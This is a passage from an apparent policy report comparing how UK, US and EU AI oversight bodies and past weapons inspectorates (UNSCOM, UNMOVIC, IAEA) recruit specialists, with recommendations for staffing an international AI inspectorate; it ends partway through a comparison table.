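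In October the AI Security Institute was inviting expressions of interest in the job of research director, one of eight in its *Current openings*. So much change among the leaders could unsettle a young organisation, but it shows little about whether the other 100 or so technical staff are staying. The two-year appointments will give a better idea. The earliest on the Commission's list should end around April 2027, when the institute will learn how many of those people want to stay and whether it can keep them.

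Burnham's government broke up the institute's parent department and moved the work into a new ministry. Computer Weekly reported that Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, said any such reorganisation takes 12 months, long enough for about three generations of frontier models. He wanted an assurance that the institute wouldn't lose momentum.

Early access to models is one of the main things the institute offers recruits. In September 2026 the White House asked labs to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, but the institute has no legal power to demand it. A longer interruption would probably have hurt hiring as well as testing.

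Parliamentary committees have supported the institute's recruitment. In May 2024 a House of Commons committee praised its "impressive and growing" team and urged the next government to keep enabling it to recruit, according to Research Professional News. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November, concluded that the institute's work had depended on access to talent and companies' voluntary cooperation, and that the government should protect both.

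### What an international inspectorate could copy

An inspectorate could adapt Class Approvals fairly easily. Member states could agree in advance on a list of specialist roles and a way of assessing candidates. The director could then appoint anyone who passed and give member states the names every six months. It would be best to write this into the founding rules. Britain needed only one regulator to agree, but changing an inspectorate's rules later might require dozens of governments to agree, including some that would prefer it to hire slowly.

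Nationality would cause more trouble, because governments will want posts for their own citizens, and strict quotas could exclude the best candidates for the 40 jobs that are hardest to fill. The inspectorate could exempt those jobs from quotas and balance nationalities across the rest of the staff. But the US and China would both care a great deal about who reads their companies' training code, and might accept the exemption only if each could reject individual candidates.

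A new inspectorate would also have no one who could conduct technical interviews. It could borrow interviewers from several national AI institutes to choose its first ten or so engineers, who could then interview the rest. It should hire an experienced technical recruiter before those engineers.

Britain's experience weakens the case for large pay supplements. UN salaries are already higher after tax than the institute's, and a supplement of $70,000 would bring a P-4 official in Paris to $220,000, nearly twice the take-home pay of the institute's best-paid engineers. But the institute's staff can live in London, publish some of their research and work from home two days a week. Inspectors would have to move abroad, travel for up to 100 days a year and keep most of what they learned secret. Part of a supplement would compensate inspectors for these conditions, and nobody has tested how many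 engineers would accept them at the UN's ordinary rates.

Location may matter as much as pay. Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe a cluster of AI evaluation firms and research groups that has grown up around the institute, including Apollo Research and the Centre for the Governance of AI. An engineer who joins the institute can change jobs later without moving house, and their partner may not need to find new work. Vienna and The Hague have plenty of experienced inspectors but far fewer AI employers. The inspectorate could put its headquarters in one of them and open a technical office in London, where engineers could build tools and review records between inspections. China might object to a London office, and a second office in an Asian city could help if it did.

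Security clearance is harder to copy because no government would trust a rival's vetting. The inspectorate could partly avoid this problem by using Confidential Computing, so that fewer inspectors see secrets. The few analysts who receive intelligence from national agencies would still need clearance from the governments that supply it. Most other inspectors might not need clearance, though host governments would probably insist on their own background checks.

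The institute's record is also a poor guide to hiring for some of the jobs an inspectorate has to fill. The institute tests models that companies choose to share, and according to The New York Times, its researchers don't receive information about how the companies trained the leading ones. Its record is therefore good evidence that a public body can hire model evaluators. The evidence also partly applies to engineers who check records of training runs, because they have similar skills. There is much less reason for optimism about hiring hardware security experts. None of the 15 job titles on the Commission's list mentions chips or hardware.

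An inspectorate would also compete with the institute for staff. Hiring forty specialists from the institute would take a third of its Research Unit, whose staff would be obvious candidates because they have already accepted public pay and passed six stages of selection. If the inspectorate hired most of its engineers from institutes like this one, governments would lose many of the people who could check its findings.

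## Recruitment at the US centre, the EU AI Office and other national bodies

The US and the European Union have also persuaded frontier AI specialists to work for public salaries, but neither seems to have as many as the UK. The US centre pays about as well as the UK institute and has the authority to hire quickly. Its main problems have been a small budget and political interference. The EU AI Office pays less, takes months to fill a post and hires only EU citizens. It is still the best guide for an international inspectorate, because it is the only one of the three that has to recruit across countries.

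### The US centre's size and budget

The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 on President Biden's instructions. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By the end of September 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It still mainly tests models that companies submit voluntarily.

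Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives the clearest indication of the US centre's size. It reported in July 2026 that the UK institute had more than three times as many staff and almost six times the funding. The US centre therefore had at most about 80 people if the staff comparison covers the UK institute's total staff of around 250, or about 30 if it covers only technical staff.

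The figure of 80 seems too high given the centre's budget. Congress gave the centre up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, and a loan from a federal technology fund raised that to about $15 million, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 people and $10 million for about 29, with nothing left for computing or contractors.

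IFP estimates that the centre would need $84 million a year to do everything the administration has asked of it. The president requested $27 million for 2027. In June 2026 a House committee approved a bill that would authorise $20 million a year until 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed an amendment to authorise $100 million, but withdrew it. He also withdrew a proposal to remove the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. An inspectorate's founders should avoid writing such a cap into a treaty, because a treaty would be much harder to amend than an American law.

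### Federal pay and hiring rules

NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* (2026), a job notice open for 20 days in February, offered $121,785 to $197,200 a year. In San Francisco, where the centre has one of its two offices, that leaves roughly $85,000 to $130,000 after tax. The UK institute's best-paid engineers take home about $120,000, so the US centre's slower growth probably has little to do with its salaries. The US centre may also be able to pay senior researchers more, since, according to IFP, special federal categories for scientists and other experts allow pay above the ordinary ceiling.

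The centre filled this post under "direct-hire authority", which federal agencies can use when they have a severe shortage of candidates. This let NIST choose anyone who met the minimum requirements, without the usual rating and ranking of applicants or preference for military veterans. The UK's Class Approvals serve much the same purpose. The notice also allowed NIST to extend the appointment for up to four years without another competition.

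Other conditions were less attractive. Applicants had to be US citizens, pass a drug test and disclose their finances every year. They might also have to serve a one-year trial period, after which the job would end unless the government certified in writing that keeping them "advances the public interest". The criteria for certification included the agency's needs and goals as well as the employee's performance. A lab engineer would therefore be giving up unvested shares for a job that could end after a year even if they did it well.

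The centre has attracted some very good people despite these conditions. Transformer reports that many consider its technical staff among the strongest in Washington, and its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead OpenAI's work on model alignment. But when NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* was last updated, on 30 September 2026, none of the centre's six teams was hiring, so permission to hire quickly was of little use to it.

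### Politics and departures at the US centre

The institute's first staffing crisis came in February 2025. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that NIST was preparing to fire all its probationary employees. Most of the institute's staff were probably on probation, since federal probation usually lasts a year or two and the institute was only 15 months old. Axios described the institute as "gutted", but the article was published before the dismissals, and the testing teams survived in some form.

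NIST, the AI centre's parent agency, continued to shrink, losing more than 700 positions in about a year through resignations and other departures, according to CyberScoop. Its Information Technology Laboratory lost about 89 people, almost a quarter of its staff, leaving 289. These figures don't include a separate count for the AI centre, but the losses would have made any NIST job look less secure.

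In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct the centre. He lasted only days, and accounts of his departure differ:

- The White House removed him four days into the job, partly because of its hostility towards Anthropic, according to Transformer.
- The Washington Post reported that officials asked him to resign, according to MeriTalk.
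- The Commerce Department thanked him for his willingness to serve and said it had decided to move in a different direction, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. In this version he was still completing his entry paperwork when the department picked someone else.

At the time, Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon, which wanted unrestricted use of its technology. The official account gives no reason for the change, so it doesn't contradict the political explanation. Whatever the sequence of events, the centre lost a director with recent experience at two frontier labs.

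His successor, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration. He resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official said the appointment was always meant to be temporary, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), so his resignation is weaker evidence of political trouble than Burns's removal. The head of NIST became acting director, and Commerce expected to name a replacement within weeks. It still hadn't named one in early November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026).

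In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Two former officials later said the White House had asked the centre to report to it informally. Some critics fear the White House will alter or suppress the centre's findings, while others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money.

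None of these reports gives pay as the reason for a departure. That is only weak evidence that pay doesn't matter, because an engineer who leaves for a lab rarely makes the news and nobody has published the centre's exit interviews. But the losses that reporters have explained came from government-wide cuts, a quarrel with a lab and changes in who controls the centre, and higher salaries would not have prevented any of them.

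Politics may also have made the centre less attractive to new staff. In June 2026 the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments of models. The centre's researchers, who earn a fraction of a lab salary, now get less public credit for their work.

The director of an international inspectorate can be dismissed only if several governments agree. In 2002 the OPCW's member states voted to dismiss its first director-general, José Bustani, at the urging of the US. A treaty could protect the director with a fixed term and a requirement that a large majority approve any dismissal, and it could leave decisions about individual specialists to the director. Funding for several years at a time would also help, since a single government could still withhold its contribution.

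### The EU AI Office's staff and targets

The AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), enforces the AI Act and can fine companies that break it. Its power to demand information and access to models took effect in August 2026. The Commission can also interview companies' employees during an investigation, and it has launched a tool for whistleblowers, according to Fortune (2026). These powers are much closer to an inspectorate's than those of the UK or US body.

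Its published staff counts mix lawyers, administrators and technologists:

- **May 2024:** the Commission said the office would have more than 140 staff when it began work that June, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024).
- **Autumn 2025:** it had more than 125 staff and had recruited 27 technology specialists in two rounds the year before, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.
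- **2026, before enforcement began:** it had more than 140, of whom over 40 worked in the AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on AI safety*. Most of the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.
- **August 2026:** the two units that enforce the rules, for safety and for regulation and compliance, had 71 people between them, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

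The EU AI Office took up to two years longer than planned to reach 140 people. The Commission doesn't appear to have set a target for technical staff. Technologists make up a majority of the safety unit, or at least 21 people, and the office as a whole probably has a few dozen, compared with more than 100 at the UK institute.

Outsiders have proposed higher targets. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, wanted over 200 people in the two enforcement units by the end of 2025, according to his article in the European Business Review. The units had 71 the following August, about a third of that. Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. These short accounts don't include a workload calculation to support either number.

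The Commission expects to recruit about 40 more people in 2027, which would bring the two units to about 111 if nobody left. Fortune reported an expansion of 38 people in July 2026, and MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* had earlier reported a plan for 53. These figures probably cover some of the same posts, so adding them would overstate the office's growth.

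### How the AI Office hires

The 2027 recruitment has more steps than either the UK or US system. European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) sets out the procedure:

1. By 8 September 2026, candidates fill in a form and choose one of four profiles: technology specialist, legal officer, operations specialist or paralegal.
2. They register separately with EPSO, the EU's central personnel selection office.
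3. When a post becomes vacant, the office searches the forms for the best matches.
4. It may invite those people to an interview, a multiple-choice computer test or both. Nobody can get a contract without passing the test.
5. Candidates who pass may still not get an offer, and the number of posts depends on the EU's budget negotiations.

Someone who applied just before the deadline and started in 2027 would have waited between four and sixteen months, compared with the week or so that AI specialists are used to. Risto Uuk, who works on EU policy at the Future of Life Institute, told Transformer that candidates have taken other jobs while waiting to hear from the office. He didn't say how many, and his organisation campaigns for stronger AI regulation, but one would expect such a long process to lose candidates.

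Senior posts have been slow to fill too. Applications for the office's lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but in autumn 2025 that post and the head of the safety unit were both still vacant.

An inspectorate could keep a pool of interested candidates, as the EU does, but test them before a post becomes vacant so that it could make an offer within days. Some candidates would have taken other jobs by then. Test results in machine learning would also go out of date, so the inspectorate might retest anyone who had waited more than a year. The technical assessment should come from people who do the work, because a multiple-choice test for the whole EU civil service is probably a poor guide to whether someone can find a forged training record.

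### Contracts and salaries in Brussels

The Commission will give its new recruits one-year contracts, which it can extend to six years in total. For someone with a permanent job elsewhere, most of the risk is in the first year, when they may have to move to Brussels and find a school for their children without knowing whether they will be there two years later. The UK's two-year appointments are only slightly more secure, but most of its recruits probably don't have to deal with a new country's housing and school systems.

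AI Office job adverts in 2025 offered between $55,000 and $120,000 a year, according to Transformer. EU staff pay little tax on their salaries, so $120,000 there is worth more than the same salary at a company, but it is below the $150,000 that an experienced inspector would take home on the UN scale. An inspectorate could therefore outbid the AI Office without paying supplements, and would probably take some of its staff.

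The EU's pay scales are also rigid. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer that they leave little room to attract people from the private sector. The 2026 call puts machine-learning engineers, lawyers and project managers in the same function group, FG IV, and has no equivalent of the UK's technical allowance. To pay engineers more through the ordinary scale, the Commission would have to raise pay for the whole group or place engineers on higher grades.

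The call is more useful as a list of skills. It describes ten kinds of technology specialist, including experts in AI chips and the hardware supply chain, in Confidential Computing, and in the security of model weights. An inspectorate would need all three. If the Commission finds good chip specialists at these salaries, an inspectorate should be able to as well, but the call shows only that the Commission is looking for them. Candidates may fit more than one description, so we can't tell how many of the 40 posts will go to each kind of specialist.

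### Nationality and the move to Brussels

The AI Office can recruit only EU citizens with a thorough knowledge of one EU language and a satisfactory knowledge of another. The UK institute accepts applicants of nearly any nationality for many technical roles. A Canadian or Indian engineer living in Brussels can therefore apply to the UK institute but not to the AI Office.

The AI Office also faces informal pressure to balance the EU's 27 nationalities. Baneth doesn't think any rule requires the office to do this, and describes the pressure as an implicit political desire for a range of perspectives. Transformer reports that it has slowed hiring and reduced the pool of candidates. If the Commission spread the 40 new posts evenly, each country would get one or two. If three of the best five chip specialists were Dutch, the office would then have to choose between hiring all three and keeping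 the balance.

An inspectorate with a hundred member states would face the same problem with even fewer posts per country. If it had 40 specialist jobs, at least 60 members would have none. That strengthens the case for balancing nationalities across the whole staff. Lawyers, investigators, technicians and analysts are available in many more countries than people who have worked on large training runs.

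Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, told Transformer that few AI specialists are EU nationals, and that those in demand often move to the US or choose cities such as London, Paris or Amsterdam over Brussels. An inspectorate could avoid part of this problem if the US, the UK and China joined the agreement, because it could then recruit citizens of the countries where most frontier labs are. But basing it in Vienna or The Hague might still deter the same people as Brussels does.

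National bodies already compete for the few people who will accept public pay. At least two AI Office employees moved to the UK institute in 2025, and Friederike Grosse-Holz moved the other way. The office's safety unit also hired Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and RAND, and Simon Möller from Google, so the office can attract good people, though it seems to do so slowly.

With only two bodies to compare, nobody can tell which of the EU AI Office's disadvantages matters most. Its salaries overlap with the UK institute's, which suggests that pay isn't the whole explanation. The UK institute also started with more than twice as much money, has no nationality rule for most technical jobs, and offers jobs in London rather than Brussels.

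### Institutes inside universities and laboratories

Some smaller countries put their institutes inside existing research organisations. In 2024 Singapore made the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University its institute. That November South Korea opened its institute inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a government-funded laboratory. Canada launched an institute the same month and ran much of its research through the National Research Council and CIFAR, a research organisation that funds academics.

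This arrangement gives a new institute immediate access to researchers, computers and a personnel office. Academics can contribute without giving up their posts, and the host may have more freedom over pay than a ministry. It suits long projects such as building verification tools, but is less suited to inspections. An inspection team may have to leave at a week's notice and keep its findings secret, which is difficult for academics who have to teach and publish.

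An inspectorate could borrow the idea for development work by funding hardware-security groups at universities in several member states to build and attack the same network monitor. Each government would then have its own experts who understood the monitor, which could make the device easier to trust. The inspectorate would still need permanent staff to choose the final design, and would have to ask whether any university group also took money from a frontier lab.

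### Which lessons recur

The UK, US and EU bodies have all hired people from frontier labs for much less than the labs pay, so it is reasonable to expect an inspectorate to fill some of its specialist posts at UN salaries. The evidence on quality and retention is much weaker, because none of the three has published figures on how many candidates refused offers or how long specialists stayed.

The UK and the US both use special hiring rules, while the EU relies on its ordinary selection system and has the best-documented delays. But the US centre's experience shows that special rules can't make up for a lack of money. An inspectorate's founders should therefore secure the budget for specialist posts at the same time as the authority to fill them quickly.

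Nationality restrictions plausibly make recruitment harder, but this is less certain. Both the US and the EU require citizenship, and the UK, which mostly doesn't, has the largest technical team. The US has so many AI specialists of its own that the rule probably limits its recruitment less than its budget does. The EU is the only clear case of a body that struggled to recruit because too few people qualified.

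Only the US case shows damage from political interference, and only the EU case shows pressure to balance many nationalities. An international body would be exposed to both, so it would be unwise to dismiss either as a local problem. No public AI body has yet built a large team of hardware specialists.

| Body | Technical staff | Advertised pay | Contract | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
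| UK AI Security Institute | Over 100 | About $70,000–120,000 after tax | Two years for the senior specialists on the published list | Security clearance and rigid promotion rules |
| US centre (CAISSI) | Unknown; probably fewer than 80 staff in total | $121,785–197,200 before tax, or about $85,000–130,000 after | Extendable for up to four years, with a possible one-year trial | Small budget and political interference |
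| EU AI Office | Probably a few dozen | $55,000–120,000, with little tax | One year, extendable to six in total | Slow hiring and a narrow choice of nationalities |

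## Hiring inspectors directly or borrowing them from governments

National AI institutes already employ many of the specialists an inspectorate would want, so borrowing them would be the fastest way to staff it. The UN borrowed weapons inspectors from governments in 1991 and had a team in Iraq within two months, whereas ordinary recruitment at the IAEA took about nine months in 2011. But a government keeps paying the people it lends and can recall them, and the UN largely stopped borrowing inspectors for its next inspectorate in Iraq. An AI inspectorate should probably borrow about half of its scarce specialists at the start and replace most of them with its own employees within a year or two.

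### How the four arrangements work

Hiring inspectors directly is the simplest option. The head of the inspectorate chooses them from the applicants, pays them from a budget that all member states share, and can dismiss them or let their contracts lapse. Article 100 of the UN Charter also forbids UN employees to seek or accept instructions from any government. What they learn on the job belongs to the organisation, and they must follow its confidentiality rules.

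In a secondment, a government proposes someone and the inspectorate decides whether to accept them. Their home employer keeps paying them. The inspectorate directs their daily work and can send them home, but it can't dismiss them from their permanent job or promote them in it. An official who wants a good post on their return therefore has a reason to please the home government, whatever undertaking they have signed. They also take home what they have learned. Confidentiality rules can forbid them to share it, but are hard to enforce when their employer is the government that wants the information.

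A "cost-free expert" is a specialist whom a member state funds, often for a particular project, while the international body sets the tasks. If the expert stays on a government payroll, the arrangement is also a secondment and raises the same doubts about loyalty.

A roster is a list of people whom the inspectorate has selected and trained in advance. They keep their ordinary jobs until it calls them, and then work for it on short contracts under the same rules as its other staff. Between calls, the inspectorate pays only for training, but it cannot make anyone come when called.

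### UNSCOM's borrowed inspectors

The Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) in 1991, after the Gulf War, to rid Iraq of chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. It began without an approved budget or any permanent posts. Governments lent and paid for almost all of its headquarters staff and inspectors, according to *Observations and Lessons Learned*, a review by UNMOVIC, the body that replaced UNSCOM. Ewen Buchanan, who worked for both bodies, said in a *Yale-UN Oral History Interview* (2001) that the UN paid the secretaries, accountants and travel clerks, and gave inspectors about $100 a day for hotels and other local costs.

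A British minister told Parliament that UNSCOM's chairman chose the inspectors (Hansard, 1991). In practice, he could choose only from the people governments were willing to release. At first many countries offered their best experts, but later they tended to send less experienced people. UNSCOM often couldn't get the same inspector back for a follow-up visit, so newcomers spent much of their time learning about the sites and the Iraqi officials who ran them. Chief inspectors got three days of training before a mission, and everyone else learned on the job.

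This turnover would do more harm to an AI inspectorate, because an engineer who has spent three days reading a company's training code can check the next quarter's changes fairly quickly, while a replacement has to read the code from the beginning.

UNSCOM still needed cash, even with free staff. Buchanan put its cash costs at $15 million to $16 million every six months once it had an income from Iraqi oil sales. Before that, it relied on donations and frozen Iraqi assets, and its first chairman complained that he spent much of his time raising money. Governments also lent equipment, such as German helicopters and British computers.

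All this help left a strong impression that the US, and to a lesser degree the UK, had too much influence over UNSCOM. Iraq used allegations of spying as an excuse to expel first the American inspectors and then everyone else.

UNSCOM still supervised the destruction of large stocks of chemical weapons, and it collected enough evidence to make Iraq admit to parts of a biological weapons programme that it had hidden. Borrowed inspectors can do good technical work. It was harder to persuade Iraq and sympathetic governments that the inspectors worked for the UN.

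### UNMOVIC's contracts and roster

In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Rice reports in *Blix Assumes Charge of UNMOVIC; Security Council Debates Oil-for-Food* that its chairman, Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, said he would open the posts to outside competition and expect complete allegiance to the UN. UNMOVIC's *Organizational plan for the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission* (2000) required the UN to pay the staff and allowed cost-free experts only in special circumstances and with the chairman's approval.

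Trevor Findlay, a specialist in treaty verification, writes in the Arms Control Association's *Looking Back* that the change was partly meant to keep national intelligence agents out of the inspection teams. Blix also said that intelligence would flow only one way, from governments to UNMOVIC.

About two-thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had left by the time Blix wrote his plan. Those who remained had to compete for posts at UNMOVIC, which eventually kept perhaps a third of UNSCOM's experienced staff.

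Blix took up his post in March 2000, and by the end of August UNMOVIC had trained its first 44 inspectors, from 19 countries (Devenport, *Arms Inspectors Ready for Business*, 2000). About half stayed in New York as core staff and the others went into a reserve (Arms Control Association, *UNMOVIC Releases Modified Readiness Report*). Iraq refused to admit them for more than two years, and UNMOVIC used the time to train more. By February 2003 it had trained 380 people of 55 nationalities, including 49 from headquarters (UNMOVIC, *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman*, 2003).

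When Iraq gave way in November 2002, the first inspectors reached Baghdad in less than three weeks. Over the next 111 days UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites. At the end of February it had 84 inspectors in Iraq, about as many as its predecessor at its peak. (Al Bawaba's *UN* gives UNSCOM's peak as 130 staff in Iraq, two-thirds of them inspectors.)

UNMOVIC still borrowed some of its support staff. New Zealand lent medical and communications staff, Switzerland supplied people to refurbish the Baghdad offices, and private companies provided the aircrews. Their loyalty mattered much less because none of them had to judge whether Iraq was complying. An AI inspectorate could likewise keep borrowing people to run its computers or secure its offices long after it stopped borrowing inspectors.

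Governments also kept some say over who joined. According to the Mail & Guardian, a South African newspaper, Blix's representative told reporters that governments had provided about half the staff and that UNMOVIC had found the rest through advertisements. Since the UN employed nearly all of these people, "provided" probably means that governments nominated them. Governments can find candidates this way, while the inspectorate tests, trains and pays them. This is a good compromise, though it still favours governments that know where to find suitable people.

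It is hard to tell how much the new contracts improved the inspections, because UNMOVIC also had two years to prepare and better detectors, and Iraq faced invasion if it refused access. A much longer American-led search after the war did not overturn UNMOVIC's main findings, but an organisation with the same advantages might have reached them with staff lent by governments.

UNMOVIC concluded that an inspectorate should hire staff on fixed-term contracts, because people will suspect that lent staff are loyal to their governments first. It had an interest in defending its own system, but it was fairly open about the drawbacks. It praised the experts UNSCOM had borrowed in its early years, and admitted that it had so few experienced staff that its inspection and report-writing branches competed for them.

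### How long direct hire takes

*Review of Management and Administration in the International Atomic Energy Agency* (Zhang and Inomata, 2012), an assessment by a UN oversight body, has the best figures on recruitment at an existing inspectorate. It gives separate figures for the time the IAEA spent drafting a vacancy notice and the time from publishing the notice to approving an appointment.

| Year | Drafting the notice | Notice to approval | Total |
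| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2008 | 18 weeks | 45 weeks | 63 weeks |
| 2009 | 16.5 weeks | 38.5 weeks | 55 weeks |
| 2010 | 13.5 weeks | 25.5 weeks | 39 weeks |
| 2011 | 15 weeks | 23 weeks | 38 weeks |
| Target | 5 weeks | 18 weeks | 23 weeks |

Zhang and Inomata also write that recruitment time fell from more than 50 weeks in 2009 to about 23 in 2011. The 50 weeks seem to include drafting and the 23 don't, so this overstates the improvement. The IAEA shortened the whole process by about 30%, from 55 weeks to 38, partly by reducing the number of steps from 36 to 22 and putting the process online.

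The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives states 120 days, or about 17 weeks, to move their chips into declared facilities. If an inspectorate started recruiting on the first day and worked at the IAEA's 2011 pace, it would approve its first appointment 21 weeks after that deadline. The new inspector would then have to resign from their old job and move abroad. Even if the inspectorate met the IAEA's target, the approval would come six weeks after the deadline. Founders could save up to 15 weeks, at almost no cost, by drafting the vacancy notices while governments were still ratifying the treaty.

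The IAEA was still trying to shorten recruitment in 2025, but its latest staffing report, *Staffing of the Agency's Secretariat* (2025), covers vacancies rather than hiring times. In June 2025, 199 of its 1,335 professional posts were vacant, up from 144 two years earlier. The agency blamed the increase on a tight budget, which had delayed recruitment. It made 175 appointments in those two years, while 249 people left.

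The IAEA didn't generally lack applicants, since each vacancy attracted an average of 142, but this doesn't mean that 142 machine-learning engineers would apply for an inspector's job. The vacancies also show that direct hire doesn't make an inspectorate fully independent of governments. No government can recall an IAEA employee, but governments can keep the post empty after the employee leaves by holding down the budget.

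### Cost-free experts and support programmes

The IAEA has always relied on some help from its members. The US runs a support programme for nuclear safeguards, and an office at Brookhaven National Laboratory recruits Americans for it. Some become cost-free experts, and others become junior professional officers, who are early-career staff paid for by their governments. The office also encourages Americans to apply for regular IAEA posts.

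*Next Generation Safeguards Initiative Workshop on Enhanced Recruiting for International Safeguards* (Pepper, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2008) reports on a 2008 workshop that asked 44 people from laboratories, universities, companies and government how to place more Americans in the IAEA's safeguards department. It describes putting enough well-qualified US citizens into key posts as an important aim of American non-proliferation policy. One suggestion was to send people to the IAEA as experts or consultants first, so that its staff would already know them when they applied for permanent jobs.

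Borrowing staff from governments lets the IAEA see people work before it hires them. But a rich state can use this to turn a temporary loan of staff into lasting influence. Candidates from a state that can't afford to lend anyone have to compete with people the recruiters already know.

Sixteen states, including the US, China, Russia and the UK, have agreements with the IAEA to fund junior professional officers, but they paid for only 57 between June 2023 and June 2025. Even if all 57 had served at the same time, they would have equalled about 5% of the agency's 1,136 regular professional staff. The IAEA uses many more consultants. It had 280 in June 2025, paid from its regular budget for tasks with a fixed end date and often available at short notice. An AI inspectorate could hire consultants in this way for much of the work of building verification tools, without asking governments for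 experts.

Being lent can also harm a specialist's career. Pepper and colleagues found that managers at the US national laboratories didn't always value time spent at the IAEA and that returning staff struggled to regain their security clearance. Many candidates had partners who couldn't find work in Vienna. An agreement to lend AI specialists should guarantee their old jobs, count the time towards promotion and restart the clearance process several months before they return. Without such terms, governments might promise specialists but find that the good ones refuse to go.

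### Who controls a roster

UNMOVIC's roster is an attractive model for an AI inspectorate, which would need 122 more visiting inspectors in its first four months than later. People on a roster could fill those extra places, and they would already know each other if they had trained together. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament group, warned that inspectors hastily lent by governments would arrive with uneven training and no experience of working as a team.

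But a roster must list many more people than are inspecting at any one time. UNMOVIC had trained 331 people, not counting its headquarters staff, by the time it had 84 inspectors in Iraq, or nearly four for each inspector there. At that ratio, the 122 extra AI inspectors would require a roster of about 480. If one inspector in five were a machine-learning engineer, the roster would need almost 100 of these engineers, about as many as the UK institute's entire technical staff.

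The ratio is only a rough guide, because UNMOVIC rotated its inspectors and covered several kinds of weapon. Even at half the ratio, the inspectorate would struggle to find enough machine-learning engineers whose employers would release them at a few weeks' notice. A roster is better suited to data-centre technicians, power engineers and interpreters.

Most experts on UNMOVIC's roster said they were still interested and available after UNMOVIC withdrew from Iraq in 2003, according to UN News' *Iraq*. An AI roster would probably shrink faster, because members would change jobs more often and some would move to companies under inspection.

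The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 gives governments more control over who goes on the list. States nominate inspectors, the head of the test-ban organisation can propose members of its own staff, and any state can reject a name within 30 days. If a state requests an inspection, a team of up to 40 has to arrive within six days. The team can't include anyone from the requesting state or the inspected state. The treaty has never taken effect, so nobody has used the list for a real inspection.

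Under the nationality rule, if China asked for an inspection of an American data centre, the team could include neither Americans nor Chinese, and those two countries have most of the people who have worked on the largest training runs. Allowing each state to reject inspectors would shrink the list further. An AI treaty could instead limit the number of rejections, or let a state keep a person away from its own sites without removing them from the list. In either case, the inspectorate would need specialists from third countries such as the UK, France, Canada and Singapore, even if they were harder to recruit.

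### Borrowing when governments lack specialists

Borrowing suited UNSCOM partly because many of the people who understood Iraq's weapons already worked for governments. Very few people had produced chemical or biological agents in bulk or put them into weapons, and they came from a handful of states. Most people with the equivalent expertise in AI work for companies. Borrowing 40 specialists from the UK institute, the US centre and the EU AI Office would take roughly a fifth of their specialists, and those governments could then test fewer models at home.

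Governments can also lend people they don't employ. Buchanan had already left the British Foreign Office when a former colleague offered him a job at UNSCOM, and the Foreign Office paid for the post. This was common. By February 1999 Britain had supplied 300 people to the inspections in Iraq, and only 14 of them were Foreign Office employees, according to Hansard (1999). The rest came from the armed forces, other departments, industry and universities. The Foreign Office recruited and administered them and paid most of them.

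Governments could do the same for an AI inspectorate. Britain might hire a university cryptographer for two years under its Class Approvals and send them straight to the inspectorate. The US could use its direct-hire authority. If ten governments each found four people, the inspectorate would have its 40 specialists without going through a single slow hiring system. Governments also know their own universities and companies better than a new international recruiter would.

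But this wouldn't create more specialists. The ten governments would approach many of the same people, and might bid against each other as well as against the labs. It also wouldn't do much to close the pay gap if lenders paid their usual salaries, since even the UK institute pays its engineers less than the UN scale would. The inspectorate would still have to ask for a supplement or pay one itself. And someone a government hired specifically to join an inspectorate may look less independent than someone who applied on their own.

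Loans make the most sense for people whom an inspectorate could never hire directly, such as hardware-security experts at intelligence agencies and national laboratories. They would find it hard to resign, work abroad for several years and then regain their clearance. But rival governments would trust these people least. The inspectorate could keep them away from inspections and have them attack its network monitors and chip seals in a laboratory. If American and Chinese experts each tried to break the same device and both failed, their loyalty to their own governments would make the result more convincing.

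Saving money is a weaker reason to borrow inspectors. Forty experienced specialists on the UN scale would cost the inspectorate about $7.4 million a year, before any supplements. If the lending governments paid them instead, those governments would spend a similar sum, so borrowing would mainly move the cost from all the members to the few that lend.

### What to use at the start and later

The table compares the arrangements for an inspectorate that needs 40 scarce specialists. The last two columns are judgements.

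| Arrangement | Speed | Who pays | Main risk | First year | Settled body |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
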